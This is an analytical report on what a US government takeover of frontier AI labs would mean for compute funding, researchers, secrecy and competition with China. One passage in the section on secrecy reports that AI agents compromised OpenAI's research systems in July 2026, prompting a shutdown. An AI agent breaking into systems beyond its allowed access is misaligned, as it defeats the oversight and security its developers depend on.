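Under priority access, the labs would lose almost no usage data. Under state direction, they would still get some data from business users, and the government could pay those businesses to share more. Under full nationalisation, the only usage data would come from government users and the programme's own staff.

A lab would first lose its ability to test new versions on the public. Cursor, for example, gives different versions to different users and compares the results. Without consumers, a lab would take longer to notice that an update had made answers ruder, vaguer or more flattering. The loss would start to matter within weeks, though paid testers could catch many obvious faults.

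Within a year of a halt to consumer AI, models would probably improve more slowly at conversation, everyday advice and handling vague requests. Stored chats would reduce the slowdown. Anthropic, for example, keeps chats for up to five years if customers have agreed to their use in training. But a government that used them in a military model would betray the trust of people who had agreed to something quite different, and courts might stop it. Progress in coding, mathematics and cyber operations would depend much more on compute, researchers and new tasks whose results can be checked than on stored chats.

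After the first year, rare failures would become a larger problem. If a model made a dangerous mistake once in every ten million prompts, the mistake would occur 250 times a day on a service with 2.5 billion daily prompts, but only about once a month on GenAI.mil, which gets about 330,000 a day. The person who saw it might not report it. Stored chats would also become less useful as people began to use new software and expect more from AI.

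A state programme would also miss some unplanned uses. Consumers try things that no official would think to specify, and some turn out to be valuable to everyone. Military staff would find some of these uses, but they do a narrower range of work and have less freedom to experiment.

The government could replace some of the lost consumer data by paying ordinary people to use a test version. Paying 100,000 people $20 an hour for five hours a week would cost $520 million a year, far less than a leading lab spends on compute. Paid testers would invent some of their requests and care less about the answers than someone with a real problem, but they would still find many failures that soldiers and engineers would miss.

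## Could defence money replace the consumer market?

Defence money could pay for the compute that the leading labs use today, but it probably couldn't add more as fast as they do. Stopping consumer service would free many chips, but only once. After that, a state programme would probably grow more slowly than labs with paying customers and eager investors, so its early gain would shrink. On recent figures, the gain would last between two months and a year, unless a crash had already slowed private growth.

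### What AI costs each year

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend $720–740 billion on capital projects in 2026, most of it on data centres and chips. They spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier, as Fitzgerald reported in *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). The market researcher TrendForce expects capital spending by nine cloud companies, four of them Chinese, to rise from $957 billion in 2026 to more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

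A government that took over the labs would not have to replace all of this. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five US labs with the most compute together used less than half the world's supply at the end of 2025. Much of the rest probably went to advertising systems, other cloud customers and smaller developers.

OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their compute, so their yearly bills are much smaller than the cost of the buildings and chips. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of nearly $40 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Together they spend about $90 billion a year.

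The usual comparisons for a national effort are the Manhattan Project, which cost 0.4% of US output in its peak year, and the Apollo programme, when NASA's budget reached 0.8%. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) converts both into current dollars.

| Spending | Per year | Share of US output |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute, 2026 | About $90 billion | 0.3% |
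| Manhattan Project at its peak | $122 billion | 0.4% |
| NASA at the peak of Apollo | $244 billion | 0.8% |
| Capital spending by four US technology companies, 2026 | $720–740 billion | 2.3% |
| US defence budget request, fiscal year 2026 | About $1 trillion | 3.2% |

The technology companies' figure includes some construction abroad and some that has little to do with AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. Even so, four companies are spending nearly three times as large a share of the economy as Apollo did.

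### Who pays now

Anthropic's customers already cover its compute bill. Compute and infrastructure cost 48% of its revenue in the second quarter of 2026, down from 251% in early 2025, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026). By the end of June the company had raised $141.1 billion from investors and still held $131.7 billion, so most of the investors' money is for future growth.

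Most of Anthropic's revenue appears to come from businesses. About 11,900 of them pay it more than $100,000 a year (Tully, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, 2026). The investment firm InterCapital lists API sales as the largest source of revenue, ahead of direct contracts with companies and consumer subscriptions, but gives no percentages.

OpenAI depends more on consumers. In early 2026 it said businesses brought in roughly 40% of its revenue, and it expected their share to match that of consumers by the end of the year. Halting consumer service would therefore cost OpenAI about half its revenue. It would also save money, because most ChatGPT users pay nothing but still use compute.

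Google would lose the least. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that its search business had $63.4 billion in revenue in the third quarter. A ban on chatbots would leave most of that revenue intact, though a ban that also covered AI answers in search results might not.

The government could afford to replace the lost subscriptions. OpenAI's total annualised revenue was just over $20 billion at the end of 2025. Even if its consumer revenue alone has since reached $30 billion a year, that is about 3% of the defence budget.

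Replacing the investors would cost far more. jhallard describes a loop in which revenue supports a lab's valuation, a high valuation makes it easier to raise money, and the money buys the compute and staff for the next model. Investors put in money now because they expect much larger revenue later. Closing the consumer market would reduce that expected revenue and might scare off investors in the business market too.

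The cloud companies have less spare cash to fill the gap than their size suggests. Capital spending will take nearly all of their operating cash flow in 2026, according to *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* (Saxena, 2026). Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after capital spending, fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion in a year. In June, Google planned to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion, Axios reported in *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). These companies would probably keep building for a state programme, but only if the government signed long leases.

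### What the defence budget could cover

The Trump administration asked for about $1 trillion for defence in fiscal year 2026 and about $1.5 trillion for 2027. Most defence money pays for wages, maintenance, fuel and weapons. The 2026 request included $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, most of it for drones. It also included about $179 billion for all military research and development, which is less than the four technology companies spend in one quarter.

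The Pentagon's request of $30.4 billion under the Defense Production Act for 2027 would cover about two weeks of the four companies' spending. Much of it is already designated for specific uses, including $6.8 billion for critical chemicals, $6.4 billion for strategic materials and $5.6 billion for missiles and munitions, according to the Congressional Research Service. Current military AI contracts are smaller still. The 2025 contracts with four labs were worth up to $200 million each, and Anthropic took in nearly that much per day in the third quarter of 2026, when its revenue was $16.8 billion (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*).

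A president who wanted to fund the labs would therefore need new money from Congress. How much depends on how fast the programme is meant to grow. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year. If a programme's compute grows *g* times a year, its bill therefore grows about *g* ÷ 1.3 times. Starting from the $90 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic spend now, the yearly cost would be:

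| Growth in compute | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times a year | $90 billion | $104 billion | $120 billion | $138 billion |
| 2.5 times a year | $90 billion | $173 billion | $333 billion | $640 billion |
| 4 times a year | $90 billion | $277 billion | $852 billion | $2.6 trillion |

Congress could afford the spending in the first row, which by 2029 would be about a seventh of the 2026 defence request. Spending in the second row would pass Apollo's share of the economy between 2027 and 2028. The third row is close to the labs' recent pace, and by 2029 it would cost more than twice the 2026 defence request. Private companies could not keep up that pace for long either. Epoch AI expects the labs' growth to slow within a few years unless AI makes the economy grow much faster.

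A government that took over an AI company would also have to deal with its existing commitments. Anthropic's stock market filing lists seven compute contracts worth $630 billion in total, and it can't cancel about 70% of that, or $441 billion, by Tully's account. Mowshowitz puts the commitments higher, at roughly $800 billion. Kahn points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026) that customers, by contrast, can leave at any time. If the government stopped Anthropic's sales, it would have to honour those contracts, renegotiate them or let the company go bankrupt.

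Full nationalisation would be the most expensive case because the government would also need the data centres. Some forecasters expect OpenAI and Anthropic each to have 5–6 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2026, or about 11 gigawatts between them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has put the cost of one new gigawatt at $50–60 billion. At $50 billion per gigawatt, the two companies' capacity would cost about $550 billion to build new. The government would pay less for used chips, and even less if it bought them after a crash.

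### How large could a national project be?

In July 2025 Berg and Ho estimated what the United States could achieve if it pooled private compute and spent Apollo's share of national output on AI, about $244 billion a year for three years. One of their two methods works like this:

1. Hardware takes 80% of the money.
2. Each dollar buys about 22 billion operations per second, and this improves by 30% a year.
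3. Three years of purchases therefore provide about 1.7 × 10^22 operations per second.
4. Less precise arithmetic doubles the speed, but the chips achieve only 40% of their maximum.
5. In a 100-day training run, they perform about 1.2 × 10^29 operations.

The other method extended the trend in Nvidia's sales and gave about 3 × 10^29, using the equivalent of 27 million H100s (an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of compute). Berg and Ho settled on 2 × 10^29 by the end of 2027, which is about 10,000 times the compute that trained GPT-4 and about two years ahead of the trend at the time.

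An Apollo-sized budget would no longer speed up the industry as a whole, because the four technology companies now spend about three times the $244 billion a year that Berg and Ho imagined. Chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s worldwide by the end of 2025, roughly 13 million of them that year. If sales grow 2.5-fold in 2026, in line with Epoch AI's latest estimate, the total will pass 50 million by the end of the year.

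A national project could still pool compute that is now split between competitors. Berg and Ho thought this alone would give the largest project four to five times as much compute and bring progress forward by about a year. The gain looks slightly smaller on more recent figures. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s. Adding Epoch AI's rough estimates for Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta's lab brings the total to around six million, between three and four times what OpenAI had. Pooling compute, like halting consumer service, would produce only a one-time gain.

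Berg and Ho also name some weaknesses in their estimate. A war over Taiwan, which might be the reason for the project, could cut off most of the chips. Very large training runs need a series of trial runs first, and more money doesn't shorten each trial much. The estimate also assumes ample funding and political support.

### How long would the gain from a halt last?

Suppose research uses a share *r* of a lab's compute and consumers use a share *c*. If the lab stops consumer service and gives those chips to its researchers, their compute grows by a factor of

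*f* = (*r* + *c*) ÷ *r*

If research and consumers each use 40% of the compute, and businesses and government use the other 20%, then *f* = 0.8 ÷ 0.4 = 2, so researchers have twice as much compute as before.

Now suppose the lab's compute would have tripled every year in private hands but grows only 1.5 times a year under the state. Each year the programme's compute halves relative to what the lab would have had. The gain has gone after

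*t* = ln *f* ÷ ln(3 ÷ 1.5) = ln 2 ÷ ln 2 = 1 year

After two years, the researchers would have half the compute they would have had without the takeover, and after three years, a quarter. These inputs are round numbers used to illustrate the calculation, not estimates of any real lab.

The state programme stays ahead for longer in total research compute used since the takeover, keeping its lead for about 20 months in this example. A government that wanted one better model within a year might therefore gain from a halt, even though it would lose from the same halt over three years.

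For real labs the one-time gain is probably smaller. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on compute for research and training and $2.7 billion on running models for customers. If consumers accounted for a quarter of the $2.7 billion, which is a guess, stopping their service would raise research compute by 17%. Stopping service to all customers would raise it by 66%. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI spent $5 billion on research and training compute in 2024 and roughly $2 billion on serving users. If consumers accounted for three-quarters of the $2 billion, the gain would be about 30%.

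OpenAI's compute grew about four times a year up to the end of 2025. The amount of new AI computing capacity sold worldwide is growing 2.5 times a year, which is a better guide to the longer run because the labs can't grow faster than the supply of chips forever. The table shows when a state programme would lose its gain if it grew 1.5 times a year.

| What stops | One-time gain (*f*) | Private growth of 4 times | Private growth of 2.5 times | Private growth of 1.5 times |
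|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer service, Anthropic's 2025 spending | 1.17 | 2 months | 4 months | Never |
| Consumer service, OpenAI's 2024 spending | 1.3 | 3 months | 6 months | Never |
| All outside service, Anthropic's 2025 spending | 1.66 | 6 months | 12 months | Never |

These shares are out of date, and they measure dollars rather than operations. Serving customers may take a larger part of the labs' compute now that sales have grown so much. But even if a halt doubled research compute, the gain would last only about eight months against private growth of 4 times a year, or 16 months against growth of 2.5 times a year.

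A government could get more research compute by capping consumer service at its current level than by halting it. Suppose the illustrative lab starts with 1 unit of compute and grows to 3 in a year under a cap. Consumers still use 0.4 units, businesses and government use 0.6, and 2.0 are left for research. With a full halt and growth of 1.5 times, research would have 1.2 units. Growth might slow somewhat under a cap, since consumer revenue would stop rising so fast, but research would still get more compute than under a halt as long as total compute more than doubled.

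### What if a crash came first?

The answer changes if private investment has already collapsed. If a crash has cut growth in private compute to 1.5 times a year, the same as the state programme's, the programme's advantage does not shrink. In the illustrative case, its researchers continue to have twice as much compute as they would have had without the takeover. If private growth falls to 1.2 times a year, the advantage grows to 2.5 times after one year and about 3.1 times after two.

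This is the best financial argument for a takeover. Growth of 1.5 times a year would be disappointing in a boom but impressive in a slump, and Congress could probably afford it. But the argument depends on the crash having slowed the growth of compute, which a fall in share prices doesn't prove. With the money from its November share sale, Anthropic should have more than $200 billion, enough to pay its current compute bill for about five years. Chips that cloud companies have already ordered would also keep arriving for a while.

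A serious threat of nationalisation could also cause the slowdown that officials were trying to fix. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* lists changes in investor sentiment and tight regulation among the most credible reasons why compute growth might slow, and such a threat could bring about both. In that case, the takeover should be compared with the faster private growth that would have happened without the threat, rather than with the slump.

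### Can chips that serve users train models?

Many of the chips that serve customers can also be used for research and training. Labs use the same Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips for both, and already move some back and forth. The Chinese lab DeepSeek said in 2025 that it used all its servers for customers at busy times and moved some to research and training at night. jhallard thinks a lab could put existing capacity to a new use within weeks, whereas new chip orders take months or years.

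The chips are more useful for some kinds of training than others. A large pre-training run needs very fast links between its chips because they constantly exchange results. A chatbot can run on many small groups of chips in different cities, and connecting those groups well enough for one big run could mean rebuilding the network. Some newer chips also suit inference much better than training. In December 2025, Nvidia paid the chip company Groq about $20 billion for technology of this kind.

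But large final runs accounted for only 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and training compute in 2024, and many experiments fit on smaller groups of chips. Reinforcement learning is especially well suited to chips that previously served users, because the model spends much of the time producing attempts at a task, which is inference. The same chips could also generate synthetic data or run AI agents that help with research.

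When a cloud company sells access to a lab's models, the lab may not be able to switch the computing capacity used for this to research, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Epoch AI roughly estimates that this capacity adds about a quarter to OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute.

### Limits that money doesn't lift quickly

Even a generous defence budget would run into shortages of chips and power. Microsoft cut its planned 2026 spending by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity, while its finance chief, Amy Hood, said demand still exceeded supply. In August, TrendForce expected AI server shipments to rise by only 31% in 2026, as Evertiq reported in *AI server shipments forecast raised to 31% YoY in 2026* (2026), although the big cloud companies' capital spending was on course to double. Newer servers are more powerful, so compute is growing faster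 than the number of servers. But EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026) attributes part of the growth in budgets to higher equipment costs. Epoch AI estimates that the hourly price of renting a chip has risen by about 30% in 2026.

In such a market, some of the extra government money would go into higher prices. Priority orders would move the state programme to the front of the queue, but it would be getting chips that would otherwise have gone to other American buyers, so the country would have no more compute than before. New chip factories take years to build, and the most important factories are in Taiwan, where a US priority order has no direct legal force.

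Electricity is a similar problem. Berg and Ho calculated that their project would need 7.4 gigawatts at one site, more than New York City's average demand of 5.7 gigawatts. Power plants of more than 3 gigawatts have usually taken about five years to build. They thought the government could avoid the wait by concentrating new gas plants, already planned for 2027, near the site for about $8 billion. They also suggested using the Defense Production Act to requisition electricity from nearby plants. The act no longer authorizes requisitioning, so the president would have to rely on priority orders and allocations. Local customers might lose some of their electricity until replacement plants opened.

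A crash would ease these shortages for a time. If private buyers cancelled their orders, the government could buy chips, half-built data centres and grid connections for much less than they cost now. But to keep adding capacity for several years, it would have to order enough to stop chipmakers and power companies from cancelling their expansion plans.

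## What would a takeover do to researchers and the pace of research?

A takeover would probably slow AI research, because some researchers would leave and the rest would work under tighter secrecy. Pooling the labs' chips and methods could offset those losses, and might outweigh them for a year or so if most of the staff cooperated. AI agents now do much of the work, so a state would need fewer willing researchers than in 2025. But the people who direct those agents and check their results have become harder to replace.

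### Why methods matter as well as chips

A lab can make a better model by using more compute or by finding methods that get more out of the same compute. Researchers express the gain from a method as a compute multiplier. A method with a multiplier of 2 produces an equally good model with half the compute. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) treats a model's capability as its training compute times all the multipliers the lab has found.

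*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) estimated these gains for pre-training. Patel and Han trained small models on combinations of public designs and datasets from 2019 to 2025, then tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data reduced the compute needed 12-fold, and better designs and training settings reduced it 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold, or 1.9 times a year. The study used only public methods and very small training runs, so the leading labs may have gained more. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that many methods that help a great deal in large runs help little in small ones.

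Post-training methods matter too. OpenAI's GPT-4o and the later reasoning model o3 were about equally good at predicting text after pre-training, but they scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, sees little difference in pre-training between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, and credits post-training with nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period.

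If private labs' compute grows by a factor of 2.5 a year and their methods improve by a factor of 1.9, the product, which Cotra calls effective compute, grows by a factor of 4.75. If a state programme's compute grew by a factor of only 1.5 and its methods improved at the same rate as the private labs', it would progress at about two-thirds of the private pace, measured by the logarithm of effective compute. If the improvement in methods also slowed by half, it would progress at less than half the private pace. A government could therefore fall behind even after securing the chips if it lost the researchers who improve the methods.

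### Who could leave, and who might have to

Many of those researchers come from abroad. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers who had papers at a leading AI conference in 2022. Among those in the top fifth who worked at American institutions, 38% had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. These figures are only a rough guide to the labs, because they include university staff and some of the researchers have since become US citizens. jhallard says that a meaningful share of lab staff have visas or dual citizenship.

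Normally only US citizens can hold a security clearance, and in 2025 a top-secret clearance took about eight months on average. A state programme that classified its best models would therefore shut out some of its staff immediately and make others wait for clearance. A Commerce Department order in June 2026 had a similar effect on a small scale, barring Anthropic's foreign employees from the company's newest models.

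A president could relax these rules. The Manhattan Project relied on émigrés such as Enrico Fermi, who became a US citizen only in 1944. But China is now the main rival, and officials who feared Chinese spying would be reluctant to clear Chinese researchers, the largest group of foreign researchers.

Pay would be a problem mainly under full nationalisation. Most federal salaries stop just below $200,000 a year, while The Wall Street Journal reported in late 2025 that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee. The government could avoid the salary limit by hiring a contractor to run the programme, as the University of California ran Los Alamos. Replacing the stock awards would be harder. Buying out employees' existing shares at a good price would also give them enough money to stop working.

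jhallard writes that a surprising number of core researchers are worth tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, and care more about their mission, their reputation and interesting problems than about more pay. This could harm a state programme, but it could also help one, because researchers who wanted to work on the best models would have few other places to go if the government controlled nearly all the large clusters of chips.

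The government could not simply order researchers to stay, because the Thirteenth Amendment forbids forced labour and the Defense Production Act does not cover employment contracts. Congress could restore the military draft, but drafted researchers could still do the minimum. The government has more influence over staff on work visas, who usually have 60 days to find a new sponsor after losing a job. jhallard suggests that officials could speed up visa renewals for cooperative labs and slow them for others, though threatening foreign researchers might drive them out of the country.

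### A thought experiment about losing the lead

jhallard describes how pressure on a single lab could cost it its lead. The scenario is a thought experiment with invented details:

1. The government forces the lab to produce a version of its model without certain refusals.
2. Employees comply but put in less effort. They work fewer late nights and write more documents to protect themselves, and the new version takes twice as long as usual.
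3. Three or four essential people leave within a month, probably starting with senior alignment researchers.
4. Managers reorganise the affected teams. New people have to learn fragile systems, and work on post-training slows throughout the company.
5. Investors lose confidence, and the government rescues the lab in return for board seats and more classified work. Clearance rules then divide the staff.
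6. The employees' shares lose value, so people who came for the money leave as well, and rivals overtake the lab.

The government ends up controlling a company that is no longer at the frontier. The early steps are plausible because managers can see whether someone came to work but not whether that person held back a good idea, and officials would find it even harder to tell. jhallard argues that officials can measure test scores and compliance, but not the speed and judgement that keep a lab ahead.

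The later steps of the scenario depend on other labs remaining free, because customers and researchers leave for somewhere better. If the government took over all the leading American labs at once, few domestic rivals would be left to hire departing staff. A crash would also reduce their job offers. More of them might then stay, but they could be less motivated, and some would move abroad or into other work.

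### How staff have used their power

OpenAI's staff have already forced its board to back down. In November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to resign. He was reinstated within five days. But Microsoft had offered the employees jobs, and they were defending a leader they liked and a company in which they held valuable shares.

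Protests over military work have had mixed results. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract expire. During the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in February 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed *We Will Not Be Divided*, an open letter urging their companies to refuse the same Pentagon demands on surveillance and autonomous weapons. In March more than 30 employees of the two companies, including Google's Jeff Dean, supported Anthropic in a court brief. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led robotics at OpenAI, resigned over its deal with the Pentagon.

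Google and OpenAI still joined the classified-network agreements in May. Far more people signed letters than resigned, which suggests that most staff would tolerate priority access. This evidence is less informative about state direction or full nationalisation, because in 2026 an engineer who disliked military work could usually work on something else at the same company. A programme with only military goals would offer less choice.

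### What secrecy would slow down

A classified programme would probably follow Groves's need-to-know rule, but in AI research it is hard to decide in advance what someone needs to know. Suppose a model's coding suddenly gets worse. The cause might be a change in the pre-training data, a fault in the reward used for reinforcement learning, or a bug in the software that connects the chips. An engineer who could see only one of these might spend weeks looking in the wrong place. One team might also repeat another's failed experiment because it couldn't read the results.

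OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 gives some idea of how tighter security can disrupt research. On 20 July, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research systems, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that runs its training environments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports a sharp fall in the compute used for reinforcement learning while teams adapted. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model to more secure systems. Over the next week, the chips assigned to Astra-class models in the reinforcement learning work it analysed fell by 59.2%. Use of other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop.

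OpenAI's researchers kept the chips busy by switching to other models, which they could do because only Astra was under the new restrictions. They would have fewer models to switch to in a programme that classified every strong model. The figures also measure only compute, so they don't show how much progress OpenAI lost.

Secrecy would also reduce outside checking. On 6 October OpenAI released mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it revised 14 manuscripts and withdrew three others after a sign error undermined an argument, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). A classified result might have a few dozen readers to catch such mistakes, instead of the thousands of mathematicians who can check published work.

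Labs already withhold even basic measurements of their progress. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that they rarely publish data on how well their models predict text after pre-training. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, wrote that OpenAI had hesitated to release its data because it would show competitors where OpenAI stood. Kaplan released Anthropic's figures in December, after OpenAI had released its own. State secrecy would do more harm if it also covered university research, because labs use that research and hire the people who do it. The wartime patent orders did the most harm to similar outsiders.

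### What pooling could speed up

A state programme could also end secrecy between the labs. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) suggests how much they hide. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic's internal data, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that "could accelerate other AI developers". If Anthropic is right, a state programme that shared this information could speed up the other labs.

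The gain from combining the labs' discoveries would depend on how much they overlap. If two labs each have a secret method that doubles the value of their compute, using both methods together would quadruple it if they are different, but still only double it if they are versions of the same method. The inventors would also have to help other teams adapt their methods.

Pooling chips would help because researchers have to test their ideas. Cotra uses a simple model in which researchers' labour and compute for experiments matter equally:

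research speed ∝ √(labour × compute)

If research compute doubles and labour halves, speed stays the same. The table applies this formula to the compute gains a takeover might bring, assuming the pooled labs would use the same share of their compute for research as OpenAI does.

| Source of extra research compute | Increase | Loss of labour that would cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping consumer service, Anthropic's 2025 spending | 1.17 times | 15% |
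| Stopping consumer service, OpenAI's 2024 spending | 1.3 times | 23% |
| Stopping all outside service, Anthropic's 2025 spending | 1.66 times | 40% |
| Pooling five labs, compared with OpenAI alone | About 3.5 times | 71% |

Labour here means useful research work rather than headcount. If a few people produce most of the best ideas, a lab could lose 15% of its research labour when a handful of them resign. A few resignations could therefore erase the gain from ending consumer service, while the gain from pooling could remain even after heavy departures. Pooling could also let researchers find methods that work only at a scale no single lab can reach.

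Merging the labs would bring in more researchers too, but adding people to a project helps less than making each person faster. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved its recent speed-up by hiring any number of people.

Ending duplicated training runs would save less compute than it seems. Large final runs took under a tenth of OpenAI's research and training compute in 2024, so most of the potential saving is in smaller experiments. Some duplication is useful, because nobody knows beforehand which approach will work. OpenAI invested early in reasoning models, and other labs followed once the results were clear. A single programme whose managers had rejected that idea might have learned much later that it worked. Officials could keep several competing teams, as Groves did when he pursued several methods of making bomb material, but that would use up part of the saving.

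A state programme could also spend less time on product launches. Google launched four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November 2026, and each launch takes staff away from longer projects. Researchers free of that schedule could pursue ideas that take a year to produce results. However, generals and members of Congress would set their own deadlines.

### How far do AI agents change the answer?

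In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. Both sets of figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November follow-up to its September report of the same name. The mix of tasks also changed, so some of the improvement may come from researchers choosing better what to delegate. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but failed 75% of the time at writing the code that serves models.

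OpenAI asked 101 people a hypothetical question about trading colleagues for AI agents, and the median respondent would give up 40% of their team for three months of access to the best agents. A government that seized a lab's weights would get those agents too, and would keep them even if researchers resigned. But it would have to let researchers use them fully, which Pentagon offices with no way to build agents have not managed. An agent is also most useful when it can read every team's results, and security compartments exist to prevent that.

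The evidence on how much agents speed up progress is less clear. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. Cotra estimates how much labour must have grown if overall progress is twice as fast. Methods are only one source of progress, so they would have to be improving two to three times as fast, which requires four to nine times as much labour under the square-root formula. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times because the easiest ideas are found first, but calls it very uncertain.

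In October, Google DeepMind released Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on its new model. The lab, by contrast, had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to the news site Decrypt, even though AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions. But on 29 November the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Progress may have sped up in the weeks between, but Kavukcuoglu was giving his impression in an interview, while the report relied on measurements.

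OpenAI's data on pre-training can also be read in different ways. Pre-training loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so a lower figure is better. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined 13 OpenAI models and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. AI-assisted research could explain this, but gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers the more ordinary explanation that OpenAI had put off larger pre-training runs and then applied two years of human research at once. The test data is also small and comes from OpenAI's own code.

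The evidence makes some acceleration likely, though not necessarily a doubling at every lab. The faster progress is, the more of it any interruption would lose. At twice the old pace, a lab that stopped for six months would lose what used to be a year's progress. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, writes that a shortage of compute for experiments has not yet cancelled the benefit of extra AI labour, but could do so later. If it did, a state's pooled chips would become more valuable.

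Agents also change which departures would slow research most. Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 10 spent choosing what to try and checking the results, and 90 spent building and running experiments. If agents do the building and running ten times faster, the project takes 19 days. Now suppose enough senior researchers resign to double the time needed for choosing and checking. The resignations would delay the project by 10% without agents, from 100 days to 110, but by 53% with them, from 19 days to 29.

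The numbers are invented, but they match what OpenAI's staff describe. Staff still complain about the agents' research judgement. Among the ideas OpenAI sampled, staff credited people with the ones behind GPT-6 Astra, though they said OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. High-level planning was only a tiny part of what agents produced in the first eight months of 2026, and when agents succeeded at tasks of four to eight hours, they had needed a person's help more than half the time.

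A government might do better to wait until AI research is automated. jhallard argues that a lab dependent on 200 irreplaceable researchers breaks under pressure, while one run by 15 executives with automated research would be much easier to control, since governments know how to pressure executives. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If it succeeds, and the system can also judge which ideas are worth pursuing, resignations would become a much weaker defence against a takeover. Until then, a government would have to persuade at least the senior researchers to cooperate before it took control.

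## Would foreign rivals overtake a state-run programme?

China could overtake a state-run American programme within a year or two if the takeover badly slowed research and Chinese labs kept up their present pace. On most broad tests in 2026, the best Chinese models were about four to eight months behind the best American ones. But Chinese labs are short of chips and learn from American models, so a takeover that cut off their access to those models could slow them too. No other government controls a lab near the frontier.

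### How far behind is China?

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score. By that measure, Epoch AI finds that every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have been seven months behind on average, and the gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

Others compared particular Chinese models with earlier American ones in 2026. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, examined DeepSeek V4 Pro. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* by the pseudonymous commentator scaling01 (2026) covers Kimi K3, which the start-up Moonshot announced in July. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured models' hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and again in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

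| Chinese model | Who measured it | Tests | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Five fields, including unpublished tests | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, using DeepSeek's results | Tests DeepSeek chose | About 2 months |
| Kimi K3 | scaling01 | Epoch index, preliminary score | 4.4–5.3 months |
| Kimi K3 | scaling01 | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2–1.6 months |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | Hacking | 4–7 months |
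| Kimi K3.1 Pro | AISI | Hacking | About 4 months |

The choice of tests makes a large difference, partly because a lab can train for public tests. CAISI calculates the chance that a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ as 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ)), which is 50% when the two are equal. On CAISI's reported scale, every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 12 times as high.

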